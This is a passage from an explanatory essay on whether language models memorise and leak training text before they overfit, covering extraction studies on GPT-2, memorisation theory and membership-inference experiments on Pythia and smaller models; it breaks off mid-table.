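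GPT-2 had not overfit in the second sense either, where test loss starts to rise as training continues. Radford and colleagues reported that all four sizes of the model "still underfit WebText" and that perplexity on held-out text was still improving with more training. The models performed similarly on training and test text, and larger models did better on both.

The study gives good reason to doubt that the leakage came from the small amount of overfitting that remained, as a defender of hypothesis A could argue. The gap was roughly 10% for every size of GPT-2, but the largest model produced ten of the Reddit links unaided and the smallest produced none. If the gap determined how much a model leaks, the two should have leaked about the same amount. The gap is a rough figure and the test used only thirteen links, but small differences in the gap can't account for a difference of ten links.

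The GPT-2 result is strong evidence against hypothesis A, at least as a guide to real models. A developer who concluded from a gap this small that the model would not leak its training data would have been wrong.

### Twelve epochs

The study is much weaker evidence about models that train for only one epoch. Carlini and colleagues set out to rebut an argument about such models, citing GPT-2's successor GPT-3 and Google's T5 as examples. But the model they attacked had trained for about 12 epochs, according to a footnote that cites personal communication with GPT-2's developers.

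The 12-epoch figure had not been public before. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, 2019) listed GPT-2's epochs as "not reported" and suggested 20 or 100. The paper argued, unusually for the time, that developers should collect more data and train on it only once. Its survey gives 100 epochs for the first GPT and 40 for Google's BERT. By that standard 12 was not many, and the extraction study describes GPT-2 as having trained for "few epochs", but the model still went through its data more than once.

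Over 12 epochs, GPT-2 trained about 120 times on the longest random string, which occurs 10 times in the training data, and about 400 times on a Reddit link that occurs 33 times.

| Text | Occurrences in WebText | Encounters over 12 epochs | Reproduced by the largest GPT-2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit link | 8 | 96 | No |
| Random string, 87 characters | 10 | 120 | Yes |
| Two Reddit links | 17 | 204 | No |
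| Random string, 40 characters | 22 | 264 | Yes |
| Reddit link | 33 | 396 | Yes |
| Gettysburg Address | about 40 | about 480 | Yes |
| Random string, 40 characters | 311 | 3,732 | Yes |
| Reddit link | 359 | 4,308 | Yes |

Encountering a string 120 times is very different from encountering it once, but the encounter counts may overstate how much the model learned from each copy. GPT-2 can process up to 1,024 tokens at a time, so when copies are close together in one document, it can predict a later copy from an earlier one. The later copy then already has a low loss, and the model probably learns less from it than it would if the copy appeared on its own.

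Even a text with only one copy in WebText went through training about 12 times, so no test on GPT-2 could show whether one pass over the data is enough for leakage. The study does refute the claim that a model with a small gap between training and test loss will not leak.

It also leaves hypotheses B and C undecided. B predicts that some texts will leak despite a small gap, and they did. C predicts that these will be texts the model encountered many times, and GPT-2 had encountered every text it reproduced in the table at least 120 times. The paper doesn't give counts for all 604 texts, so it might have encountered some of the others far less often. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) later examined similar models and attributed the attack's success largely to duplicated text. Wallace and Raffel had also worked on the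 original study.

The team also found some evidence from GPT-3, one of the models they had cited as training for a single epoch. OpenAI had published 1,000 samples of its output, and Carlini and colleagues found at least one memorised training text among them. When Wallace and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with the opening of a chapter from the first Harry Potter book, it correctly reproduced about the next 240 words. Neither group reported how often the text occurred in GPT-3's training data. Wallace and colleagues point out that copyrighted works may appear thousands of times across the web, so GPT-3 could have trained on that passage many times even in one epoch.

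## Can a model memorise texts before it overfits?

GPT-2 leaked training text although its training loss was only about 10% below its test loss. This is possible because memorising a few hundred texts hardly changes the average loss over a million. If the loss on 500 of the million texts drops from 3.0 to 0.05, the average training loss falls by only about 0.0015, or 0.05%. Chance variation can easily hide this drop, since if losses on individual texts have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over a test set of 10,000 texts is uncertain by about 0.005, more than three times as much. But if each of the 500 texts contains someone's contact details, the model may leak the details of 500 people.

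A larger gap is no easier to interpret. If the test loss is 3.0 and the training loss is 2.7, a gap like GPT-2's, the model might have memorised about 100,000 of the million texts and do no better on the rest than on new text. Or it might have a slightly lower loss on every training text and be unable to reproduce any of them. The gap is the same in both cases because it averages over all the texts, and leakage depends on the texts with the lowest loss.

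To find out whether memorisation really begins before overfitting, researchers have to follow models through training.

### Correct tokens before validation loss rises

Tirumala and colleagues, at Meta AI, carried out the first systematic test. They trained models of six sizes, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 103 million tokens. Some models learned to predict the next token and others to fill in hidden ones. The team counted a token as memorised if the model ranked it first among all possible tokens, given its context:

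proportion memorised = training tokens the model ranks first / all training tokens

Tirumala and colleagues then looked at this proportion before overfitting began, which they defined as the point when validation perplexity first rose. Larger models had generally memorised more by then. They also needed fewer passes over the data to get 90% of the next tokens right, even when the team trained some of the sizes with the same learning rate (the size of each training step). The team concluded that overfitting alone could not explain why larger models memorise faster.

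Later papers, such as *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), cite this work for the general claim that language models can memorise without overfitting. The experiment supports that claim only for overfitting in the second sense, where loss on unseen text starts to rise. A model can have a large gap between training and test loss well before that. The largest model also had more than 100 parameters for every token in WikiText-103, so it had far more room to memorise its corpus than a model trained on much of the web.

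A bigger problem is that the measure of memorisation is just the model's accuracy on its training data. A good model also predicts many tokens correctly in text it has never seen. Models of all six sizes predicted 40% of the training tokens correctly within the first few epochs, but much of that was probably general skill at predicting English. Larger models are better at this, so they would score higher before overfitting even if they had memorised nothing extra.

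Getting single tokens right is also much easier than reproducing a passage. Tirumala and colleagues point out that an attacker can extract a memorised token by giving the model the text before it, but must already have that text and learns only one more token. To recite a passage, the model must get every token right. If it gets 90% of tokens right and its errors fall at random, it will complete a 50-token passage without a mistake only about 0.5% of the time. Real errors cluster in the harder passages, so the true figure could be much higher, but we can't calculate it from the accuracy score alone.

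The models learned nouns, names and numbers noticeably faster than verbs and adjectives, which bears directly on privacy because personal details consist largely of names and numbers. The team suspected that such words help a model distinguish between training examples. When they put a unique number in front of every example, a 125-million-parameter model memorised the data faster.

They also trained models on the much larger corpus used for Facebook's RoBERTa model, which has about 39 billion tokens. Training for several epochs on so much text was impractical, so they measured accuracy on each batch as the model trained on it. Larger models again reached each level of accuracy in fewer steps. But on a first pass most of each batch is new to the model, so it is hard to tell whether the larger models memorised faster or only learned the language faster.

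Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, removed that ambiguity by training models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each. A model can guess only half the bits of a new random sequence, so if it gets 90% right on a training sequence, it must have memorised most of it. Larger models again needed fewer presentations to reach that level. Random data can't show whether memorisation comes before overfitting, though, because there is nothing general to learn, so any improvement on the training sequences widens the gap between performance on training and unseen data.

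### Following individual texts through training

Eichin and colleagues tracked individual passages in Pythia, a family of openly released models with published checkpoints (copies of each model saved at intervals during training). For each model, they sampled 32 passages that occurred more than five times in the training data and 32 that occurred five times or fewer, all of which the model had memorised by the end of training. They compared these with passages of similar frequency that the finished model could not reproduce.

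In the billion-parameter model, loss on the frequent memorised passages separated from loss on the comparison passages by step 256, and loss on the rare ones did so by step 1,000. Both points fall within the first 1% of training, when loss was still dropping on all the passages. Loss flattened only around step 5,000, and the model's score on a grammar test first levelled off around step 10,000. The model was therefore learning particular passages while it was still learning basic English.

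By step 10,000 the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised passages, almost double the share in the comparison passages. It must have got more than 40% right even in passages it never learned to reproduce, which confirms that token accuracy reflects a good deal of ordinary prediction. The model took longer to learn to recite whole passages, and halfway through training it could complete only about half of the memorised passages word for word.

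The study doesn't compare training loss with validation loss, so its evidence about overfitting is indirect. Still, the losses began to separate so early that a late phase of rising test loss can hardly be the cause. More seriously, the memorised passages may have been easier to predict, which alone would have made their losses separate early.

Eichin and colleagues' main analysis suggests that there was more to it. They broke down each change in a passage's loss into contributions from the texts in the training batch and from other parts of the update. Each contribution has three factors:

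contribution = −(sensitivity × update size × alignment)

Sensitivity is how strongly the passage's loss responds to changes in the parameters, and update size is how far this part of the update moves them. Alignment, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely the update follows the direction that lowers the passage's loss. The team inserted each passage into a training batch at successive checkpoints and measured how well the resulting update aligned with that passage. For most of training, alignment averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for frequent memorised passages, about 0.25 for rare ones and about 0.18 for the comparison groups. Sensitivity and update size differed much less clearly between the groups. So for a given update size and sensitivity, training on a passage lowered its loss more if it was one of the memorised passages.

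The analysis may also explain how a model can memorise a passage with few copies, which is hard to explain under hypothesis C. Updates from other training data tended to undo what the model had learned of the frequent passages, but on average had little effect on the rare ones. However, the samples were small, and the team had to simulate the updates and leave out one component because Pythia's developers had not published everything needed to reconstruct them.

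Memorisation may also happen unevenly. In *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025) trained models for several epochs on mixtures of different kinds of data. The models memorised each kind in a distinct burst, in a consistent order, rather than retaining whatever they had seen most recently. Panwar and colleagues attribute the bursts to patterns shared within each kind of data. Patterns that were easy to learn tended to help on unseen data as well, but complex ones did not. A burst of memorisation can therefore coincide with better generalisation, and a developer who watches only for worsening test loss would miss it.

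These studies disagree about whether larger models memorise faster. Tirumala and colleagues found that they do, and Eichin and colleagues say their own results contradict this. But Eichin and colleagues drew each model's sample from the passages that model had memorised, so the larger models may have had harder passages to learn. Panwar and colleagues found that larger models may memorise later when the data have weak patterns or none, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite with random bits. Which size memorises faster seems to depend on the data and the measure.

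### When copying begins with overfitting

In at least one language experiment, memorisation appeared as hypothesis A would predict. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, studied diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. In their language model, the noise consists of masks that hide characters. The model learns to fill in the masks, and writes by starting from a fully masked text. It had about 165 million parameters and was trained on between 64 and 1,024 texts of 256 characters each from text8, a Wikipedia dataset.

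At first, loss fell on both training and validation text. Then validation loss suddenly rose, and at about the same time the model began to produce exact or nearly exact copies of its training texts. A developer who stopped training at that point would have avoided the copying. The number of training steps before copying began grew roughly in proportion to the number of training texts. The same pattern appeared in image models. One model trained on 16,384 photographs produced no copies if the team stopped training just before memorisation began.

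Favero and colleagues explain the delay with a simplified mathematical model. In this model, the time needed to learn what the data have in common does not depend on the number of training examples. But each of P examples carries only 1/P of the weight in training, so its distinguishing details take about P times as long to learn. A larger training set therefore lengthens the period in which the model has learned the general structure but not the individual examples.

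This explanation may also account for the different results from larger corpora. Each text in the text8 experiment had about the same weight, so the model should start copying all of them at around the same time, which is bound to affect the average loss. On the web, some passages appear thousands of times. By the same reasoning, a passage with 100 copies has a weight of 100/P and should be memorised about 100 times sooner, possibly long before validation loss rises. Favero and colleagues did not test this, because they varied the number of texts rather than the number of copies of any one text.

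Their result is also less general than it looks. Even the largest text8 training set had only 262,144 characters, or one for every 630 parameters. The team measured copying by comparing each generated text with the closest training text, character by character, and averaging the matches over 1,024 generated texts. Three or four copied texts before validation loss rose would hardly have changed that average. Models that generate text from left to right may also behave differently. In *The Secret Sharer*, such a model had already memorised its canary by the time test loss reached its minimum.

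### Overfitting one text at a time

Some of the disagreement is about what "overfitting" means. *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023) says that memorisation occurs when a model overfits and fails to generalise to new data. If this refers to the whole model, it conflicts with the GPT-2 result. But a defender of hypothesis A can reply that GPT-2 overfitted to the particular texts it reproduced, regardless of its average loss.

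Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, give this idea a precise form. They describe memorisation as "local over-fitting" to a single training string. To measure it, they train one model on data that include the string and another on the same data without it. The second model's loss on the string falls as it learns the language and may later rise, so they take the lowest value it reaches. The string counts as memorised once the first model's loss on it drops below that value:

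memorisation score = (lowest loss without the string − loss with it) / lowest loss without it

If the second model never gets below 2.0 on a string and the first reaches 0.5, the score is 0.75. A model that can count from 1 to 1,000 would score close to zero on that sequence, because it could produce the sequence without having trained on it. The definition avoids the main fault of Tirumala and colleagues' measure, which counts every correct prediction as memorisation. Retraining for every string would take a lot of computation, so in most experiments the team estimated the second model's value from unseen strings of similar frequency.

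Ghosh and colleagues trained models on artificial languages with known grammars, which let them control how predictable each string was. The models had often memorised some of their training strings, and sometimes many, before they reached their best performance on unseen strings, so stopping training at that point would often still leave memorised text in the model. This is better evidence than Tirumala and colleagues provide that memorisation can precede overfitting in the second sense, although it comes mainly from artificial languages and models trained for many epochs.

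The definition of memorisation can also change which strings seem most at risk. In one test with three strings, the model's loss fell below a fixed threshold first on the most frequent string, at epoch 6, and last on the rarest, at epoch 12. Ghosh and colleagues' measure reversed the order. Frequent strings shared more grammar rules with the rest of the data, so a model could predict them fairly well without having seen them, and it took longer to improve on those predictions.

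If a model can overfit individual texts, the GPT-2 result does not refute hypothesis A, but the hypothesis becomes nearly true by definition. A model that recites a random string of 87 characters must have a much lower loss on that string than a model that never saw it. Every such recitation therefore counts as overfitting, and no extraction experiment could show otherwise. Hypothesis A then no longer contradicts hypothesis B, since both allow a model with a small average gap to leak.

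Hypothesis A would then no longer offer the practical advice that made it useful. Developers could not conclude that their model would not leak just because the gap was small or the validation loss was still falling, so they would have to check individual texts.

Loss on a single text gives some warning that the model will memorise it. Eichin and colleagues used this loss at step 10,000 to predict which passages the billion-parameter Pythia model would have memorised by the end of training, and were right 84% of the time. Adding alignment and the other factors raised this to 91%. But half of their passages were memorised, a much larger share than in a real corpus. In a million texts of which 500 were memorised, a test that classified 90% of each kind correctly would find 450 of the memorised texts and wrongly flag about 100,000 others.

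## If overfitting is not required, why do models memorise?

Developers tune models for accuracy on unseen data, so they should have removed most memorisation by now if it only made models worse. It may do little harm. The blog post *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes "benign overfitting", in which a model learns the general pattern but also memorises individual examples, which distort its predictions only on very similar inputs. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) proved a stronger claim, that on some kinds of data a model can't reach the best possible accuracy on unseen examples unless it memorises training examples, including useless ones.

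### Rare examples and outliers

Feldman's theory is about classifiers. In his sense, a classifier memorises an example if it labels that example correctly only because the example was in its training data.

He assumes that the data contain many subpopulations, such as photographs of one bird species taken from one angle. A few are common, but the many rare ones together make up a large share of the data. The training algorithm isn't given the frequency of each subpopulation, and it can't reliably classify a subpopulation's members without at least one example from it.

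Suppose a company trains a classifier on 1,000 messages to separate complaints from enquiries. Half of all messages belong to 500 uncommon types, each making up one message in a thousand. The other half belong to 500,000 freak types, each making up one in a million. In a random sample of 1,000 messages, about 184 uncommon types and 500 freak types will appear exactly once.

Memorising the 184 uncommon messages helps with 18.4% of future messages, while memorising the 500 freak ones helps with only 0.05%. Ideally, the classifier would memorise only the first group, but a type that has appeared once could belong to either. If it ignores all 684, it has to guess on that 18.4% and gets half wrong, which adds about 9 percentage points to its error rate. The most accurate classifier therefore memorises all 684, although nearly three quarters of them are practically useless.

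Feldman's general result has the same form:

extra error ≥ τ × expected number of once-seen examples the model gets wrong

Extra error is the error above the lowest that any algorithm could achieve. τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once, which is about 0.27 in 1,000 for the messages. Feldman also considers a more realistic case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, whose frequencies are inversely proportional to their rank. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation. With ten categories, a model that doesn't fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum of 15%. If no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n, where n is the number of examples in the dataset, ignoring examples seen only once adds almost no error.

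Even a wrong label can be worth memorising if it is the only evidence about its subpopulation and labels are usually right. If many similar examples have the correct label, memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and can be harmful.

Memorisation of this kind improves accuracy on unseen data, but it improves accuracy on training data more, so the generalisation gap widens. The model therefore overfits if overfitting means having a large gap, but not if it means getting worse on unseen data.

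### The memorisation score

Feldman measures memorisation by comparing training with and without an example:

memorisation score = P(model gets the example right, if trained on it) − P(model gets it right, if not)

If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.15, the score is 0.8. The average score over examples and possible training sets equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. So if the gap is small, only a small share of examples can have high scores, though in a huge dataset that may still be many examples.

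Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated these scores for image classifiers. Leaving out each example in turn would take millions of training runs, so they trained thousands of models on random 70% samples of the data and compared the models that had trained on an example with those that had not. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of training examples scored 0.3 or more. Removing all of these lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The difference is modest, but the high-scoring examples included mislabelled and ambiguous photographs, so one might have expected removing them to lower accuracy less.

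The results on CIFAR-100 test the theory more directly. Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image made a large difference to the model's accuracy on a particular test image. When they removed the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the paired test images fell from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the fall in overall accuracy. Most of the affected test images depended on a single training image, as the theory predicts. The strongest pairs were mainly near-duplicate photographs, but more than 80% were weaker and usually showed similar images from different sets.

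*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) objects that the score measures generalisation rather than memorisation. Classifiers usually get nearly all their training examples right, so the score mostly depends on whether a model could have predicted the label from the other examples. The score is therefore a good measure of how much a model depends on one example, but not of how much of that example it has stored, since a classifier can memorise that a photograph shows a bobsled without storing the photograph.

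### Retaining whole examples

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) extends Feldman's argument from labels to whole examples. One of its tasks is a simplified version of next-token prediction. Each subpopulation has a hidden reference string of random bits. Each training example names a subpopulation and gives the start of its string, cut off at a random point and with some bits flipped. The model later receives a new example of the same form and must predict the next bit.

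Suppose the reference string is 10110100, and the only training example from it is 10010, in which the third bit has flipped. If the model is then given "10", its best prediction for the next bit is 0. This is wrong, but the training example is the only evidence and most bits are correct. The test prompt could end at any point, so the model needs every bit of the example. The flipped bits carry no information about the reference string, so they are irrelevant to the task, but the model must keep them too because the training algorithm can't distinguish them from the correct bits.

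If there are as many examples as subpopulations, and all subpopulations are equally common, about 37% of the examples will be the only one from their subpopulation. Brown, Bun and colleagues proved that as a model's error approaches the minimum, the model must encode almost all the information in these examples. This holds for any training algorithm and any type of model.

The theorem doesn't show that an attacker could extract the information. But in an experiment on a different artificial task, in which classifiers sorted bit strings into clusters, simple attacks recovered on average more than 97% of the bits in examples seen once.

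More data reduces the need to memorise. With twice as many examples as subpopulations, about 14% of examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and with enough data none are.

### Do these theories apply to language models?

Some of the assumptions fit text well. Text contains many rare topics and facts, and a model can't infer one person's phone number from other people's numbers.

Brown, Bun and colleagues assume that one subpopulation provides no information about another, which they acknowledge is a significant simplification for language. For example, a model trained on thousands of contracts can predict much of a new contract, and needs to memorise only details such as names and sums of money. Brown, Bun and colleagues expect weaker results to hold without this assumption. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025),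 it is unclear how far such results extend to typical datasets.

Both theories also apply only to models close to the best achievable accuracy. GPT-2 still underfit its training data, so neither implies that it had to memorise anything. The theories can explain why memorising is often worthwhile, and so why developers who choose training methods by test performance may end up with methods that make models memorise. They don't explain how ordinary training leads a model to memorise one passage and not another.

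In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) adapted Feldman's score to text by measuring the share of a document's tokens that a model predicts correctly. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Documents with unusual formats, such as all-capitals text or tables, had the highest scores, followed by news reports of specific events.

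Some of these documents also improved predictions on validation text, as Feldman's theory requires. But the largest improvements came where the validation set contained an almost identical document, and for most validation documents, no single training document improved predictions by more than a tiny amount. The models had also trained for 60 epochs, although their validation accuracy began to fall at around epoch 5, so they were not the highly accurate learners that the theory describes.

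Ghosh and colleagues' experiments with artificial languages come closer to its conditions. When the models performed best on unseen strings, they had memorised nearly all the training strings from a language that was hard to predict and a sizeable share of those from a more predictable one.

A more serious objection comes from *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, which argues that the texts language models recite are often neither rare nor noisy, unlike the examples that matter in Feldman's theory. GPT-2, for instance, readily produced a common software licence. The paper also reports that Pythia models trained on data with new passages inserted generally memorised ordinary passages better than shuffled versions of them, although shuffled text is much harder to predict. Text that a model can't predict from general knowledge is therefore not always the easiest for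 it to memorise.

Part of the disagreement comes from how memorisation is measured. If a developer removes one copy of a licence from the training data, hundreds of others remain, so the licence has a memorisation score near zero even if the model can recite it. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern among about 38,000 documents with near-duplicates, with a correlation of −0.39 between the score and the number of near-duplicates. Extraction tends to find repeated text, while the memorisation score picks out documents whose content appears nowhere else.

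We can explain why models memorise licences without Feldman's theory. A licence that appears on thousands of training pages will also appear on unseen pages, so memorising it lowers both training and test loss and need not widen the gap between them. The random strings that GPT-2 reproduced, by contrast, would probably never appear on an unseen page. But each was repeated within its document, and predicting every copy lowers the training loss, whether the copies come from one page or many.

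### How much can a model store?

Feldman's theory explains why memorising can be useful, but a model also needs enough capacity to do it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information a model can store about its training data.

They treat language models as compressors. A model that assigns probability p to a text can encode it in about −log₂ p bits, so a loss of 3.0 per token corresponds to about 4.3 bits. To separate memorisation from general knowledge, they compare the model with a reference model that represents what is generally true of such text:

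unintended memorisation = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with whichever of the two models does better

If a passage takes 300 bits to encode with the reference model and 180 with the tested model, the tested model has memorised 120 bits of it. If the passage takes 320 bits with the tested model, that model has memorised none of it.

To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues trained models on random sequences of 64 tokens, so any information the models stored about them was memorisation. As they added sequences, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits instead of 16 to represent each parameter raised average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

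Other experiments give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits from work by Allen-Zhu and Li on artificial facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' method with random labels and found about 0.8. The right figure for web text could be well below 3.6.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on real web text with all duplicates removed. On small datasets the models memorised heavily, and loss on unseen text rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity. Once the dataset exceeded that capacity, loss on unseen text fell rapidly and the models memorised less of each sequence. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room for every sequence has to store patterns that many sequences share, which lets it generalise.

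Extraction followed a similar pattern. Given the first 32 tokens of a training sequence, models trained on the smallest datasets completed every one. Models trained on the largest datasets completed training sequences about as often as unseen ones, so Morris and colleagues attribute all of those completions to generalisation. But they compared average rates, using 10,000 unseen sequences, so a few memorised texts among millions would not have shown up. They had also removed duplicates, and with them much of the kind of text that GPT-2 was most likely to reproduce.

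### Why some texts can still be stored whole

Consider a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a 40 GB corpus, roughly the size of GPT-2 and its training data. At 3.6 bits per parameter:

capacity = 1.5 billion × 3.6 = 5.4 billion bits, or 675 MB

At about four bytes per token, the corpus has 10 billion tokens. If each takes 4.3 bits to encode, the corpus contains 43 billion bits of information that a model couldn't predict from good general knowledge. The model can store at most an eighth of that, or about half a bit per token, and some of its capacity must go to grammar and general facts. If the rest were spread evenly across the corpus, the model couldn't reproduce any passage verbatim.

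But the model doesn't have to spread its capacity evenly. A passage of 256 tokens takes about 1,100 bits to store. Storing 604 of them, the number of memorised texts found in the GPT-2 study, would take about 670,000 bits, or 0.01% of capacity. Storing a repeated passage also uses capacity efficiently, because the same bits lower the loss on every copy.

Even a modest generalisation gap can correspond to most of this capacity. If the model's loss is 0.3 lower on training text than on comparable unseen text, the difference adds up to about 4.3 billion bits over 10 billion tokens.

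Membership inference can still be nearly useless on average at this scale. Morris and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 171 million sequences, about 11 billion tokens. A simple loss-based attack on the model had an F1 score of 0.55, compared with 0.5 for guessing in their tests. F1 accounts for both missed training texts and false alarms.

### What happens in a single pass?

Modern corpora are much larger relative to the models. Morris and colleagues give the example of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store 29 billion bits, or about two bits for every 1,000-token document. For models with 100 or more training tokens per parameter, their formula predicts that the loss-based attack will do no better than guessing on average. Yet a thousandth of the 8-billion-parameter model's capacity would hold about 26,000 passages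 of 256 tokens.

A single pass may fall far short of filling that capacity. Morris and colleagues trained one model on 8 million random sequences, and it stored only a little over half its usual maximum after about 250 passes over the data, going by their stated settings. They expected the total to keep rising with more epochs. *When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) found a similar limit in models trained on graphs written out as tokens. A model with 3.4 times as many parameters as a smaller one memorised a smaller share of its data, because it had trained on far fewer tokens per parameter.

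The capacity account therefore predicts that, after one pass, a model will retain almost nothing of the average unrepeated text. It is consistent with a few exceptions, most likely texts with many copies, as hypothesis C predicts.

Feldman's theory and Brown, Bun and colleagues' theorem give more reason to expect memorisation of rare texts, as hypothesis B allows. A larger corpus contains more examples of many rare subjects, which reduces the need to memorise any one example. But it also adds subjects that appear only once, and the most accurate possible model would retain details of those. Neither result shows that a real model can retain such details after a single training step on a text.

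## Does training for more epochs increase leakage?

Researchers can test directly whether more epochs increase leakage by training similar models for different numbers of epochs and attacking each one. Nearly all such experiments use membership inference because it gives a score for every text, including the great majority that nobody could extract. Their results therefore describe the average training text better than the few that a model can reproduce verbatim.

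### Near-random scores after one epoch

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. One attack used only the model's loss on a text, and the others refined that loss, for example by subtracting a second model's loss on the same text. The models were trained on the Pile, a large collection of web pages, papers, code and other text, and the team used the checkpoint closest to the end of the first epoch. For each kind of text, they took 1,000 excerpts from the Pile's training set and 1,000 from its test set.

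On a sample from the whole Pile, the loss attack had an AUC of 0.513 against the largest model, and the best attack reached 0.558. No attack had an AUC above 0.6 on any kind of text except GitHub code, where the highest AUC was about 0.72.

Even the GitHub scores may reflect little memorisation. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a "blind" attack, which looks at the texts without querying the model, scored 0.79 on GitHub code. The best real attack on a Pythia model scored 0.85 in the same test, so most of its success could have come from differences between the files the model was trained on and those it wasn't. On web pages, forum posts and scientific papers, all the attacks scored between 0.50 and 0.57.

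Duan and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to how developers train large models. The attacks' success rose quickly early in the first epoch, then gradually fell as the models trained on more data. The team tested each checkpoint on texts from its latest 100 training steps, so forgetting of older texts doesn't explain the decline. They suspect that a model overfits slightly when it has trained on little data and generalises better later.

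To study epochs, they attacked models with 2.8 billion parameters that other researchers had trained on parts of C4, a corpus of web text. Every model had trained on 55 billion tokens in total, but the number of epochs ranged from one pass over 55 billion different tokens to 14 passes over about 4 billion. AUC rose roughly linearly with the number of epochs.

Another reason for the low scores is that "new" texts often share wording with the training data. In Wikipedia articles from the test set, on average more than 30% of the seven-word sequences also occurred in the training set. Keeping only new texts with an overlap of 20% or less raised the loss attack's AUC on biomedical papers from 0.506 to 0.780. But this selection makes the new texts unlike the training data, so an attack can succeed by spotting unusual text.

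The same problem affects earlier reports of successful attacks on large language models, some with AUCs above 0.7. Those studies compared training texts from before a model's cutoff date with new texts from after it. Duan and colleagues reproduced the effect by replacing the Wikipedia test articles with articles created from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the training articles. The best attack's AUC against the largest model rose from 0.579 to 0.796. When they set each attack's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of the recent articles as training data, the attacks wrongly flagged between 7% and 11% of the original test articles, so they were partly detecting an article's date. The team could not recreate the earlier studies' exact tests, so dates may not account for all of the reported success.

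*CheckMIABench* (2026) avoids the problem by drawing both groups of texts from the training data. It tests attacks on Pythia models just before the end of their first epoch, comparing texts the models have already been trained on with texts they have not yet been trained on. Classifiers given only the texts could not tell the groups apart, and neither could the attacks, whose AUCs were not significantly above 0.5 for any model from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

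### Comparing models trained with and without a text

These results could mean that one epoch leaves almost no trace of the average text, or that the attacks are too weak to detect it. To find out which, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used a much stronger attack in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*. They trained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on parts of C4.

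For most attacks they trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of a pool of texts. About 64 of these had therefore trained on any given text and about 64 had not. For each text, the team estimated how the loss varies among models trained with it and among models trained without it, then compared the target model's loss with both:

membership score = likelihood of the target's loss if it trained on the text / likelihood if it did not

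Suppose a text has an average loss of 2.90 in models that trained on it and 2.94 in models that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.04 in both groups. If the target model's loss on the text is 2.88, the score is about 2.7, which is evidence that the target trained on it.

Few outsiders could afford to train a language model 128 times to attack one copy of it, but the experiment is useful because it gives a rough upper limit on how well cheaper attacks could do in the same setting.

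The team first tested models after one epoch of compute-optimal training, in which the developer matches the amount of data to the model's size, commonly at about 20 tokens per parameter. The table combines their results.

| Parameters | AUC after one epoch |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
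| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Every score is above 0.5, so one epoch leaves a detectable trace, but none reaches 0.7. The scores don't rise or fall steadily with model size. When models of all sizes were instead trained on the same 8.3 million texts, larger ones were consistently more vulnerable.

Pythia's lower scores probably reflect both weaker attacks and more data. By the end of the first epoch, the Pythia models had trained on about 208 billion tokens, or roughly 150 per parameter for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The largest model had only about 17 tokens per parameter, close to compute-optimal, so its lower scores are more likely due to the weaker attacks.

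An AUC near 0.7 can also overstate how much an attacker learns about a particular text. Hayes and colleagues trained the 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same 500,000 or so texts, changing only their order. The AUC hardly varied (0.752 ± 0.007), but at a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of new texts, the verdicts on 18% of the training texts were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. Order matters because models partly forget what they trained on early. In a one-epoch run of the 140-million-parameter model, the attack did little better than chance on most of the training texts, but noticeably better on those used near the end.

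### One epoch against several

The team then varied the number of epochs. The table shows AUCs at different points in four training runs.

| Parameters | Training texts | Epochs completed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 2.2 million | 1 of 1 | 0.620 |
| 44 million | 1.1 million | 1 of 2 | 0.628 |
| 44 million | 1.1 million | 2 of 2 | 0.744 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 1 of 10 | 0.573 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 10 of 10 | 0.797 |
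| 140 million | 500,000 | 1 of 20 | 0.604 |
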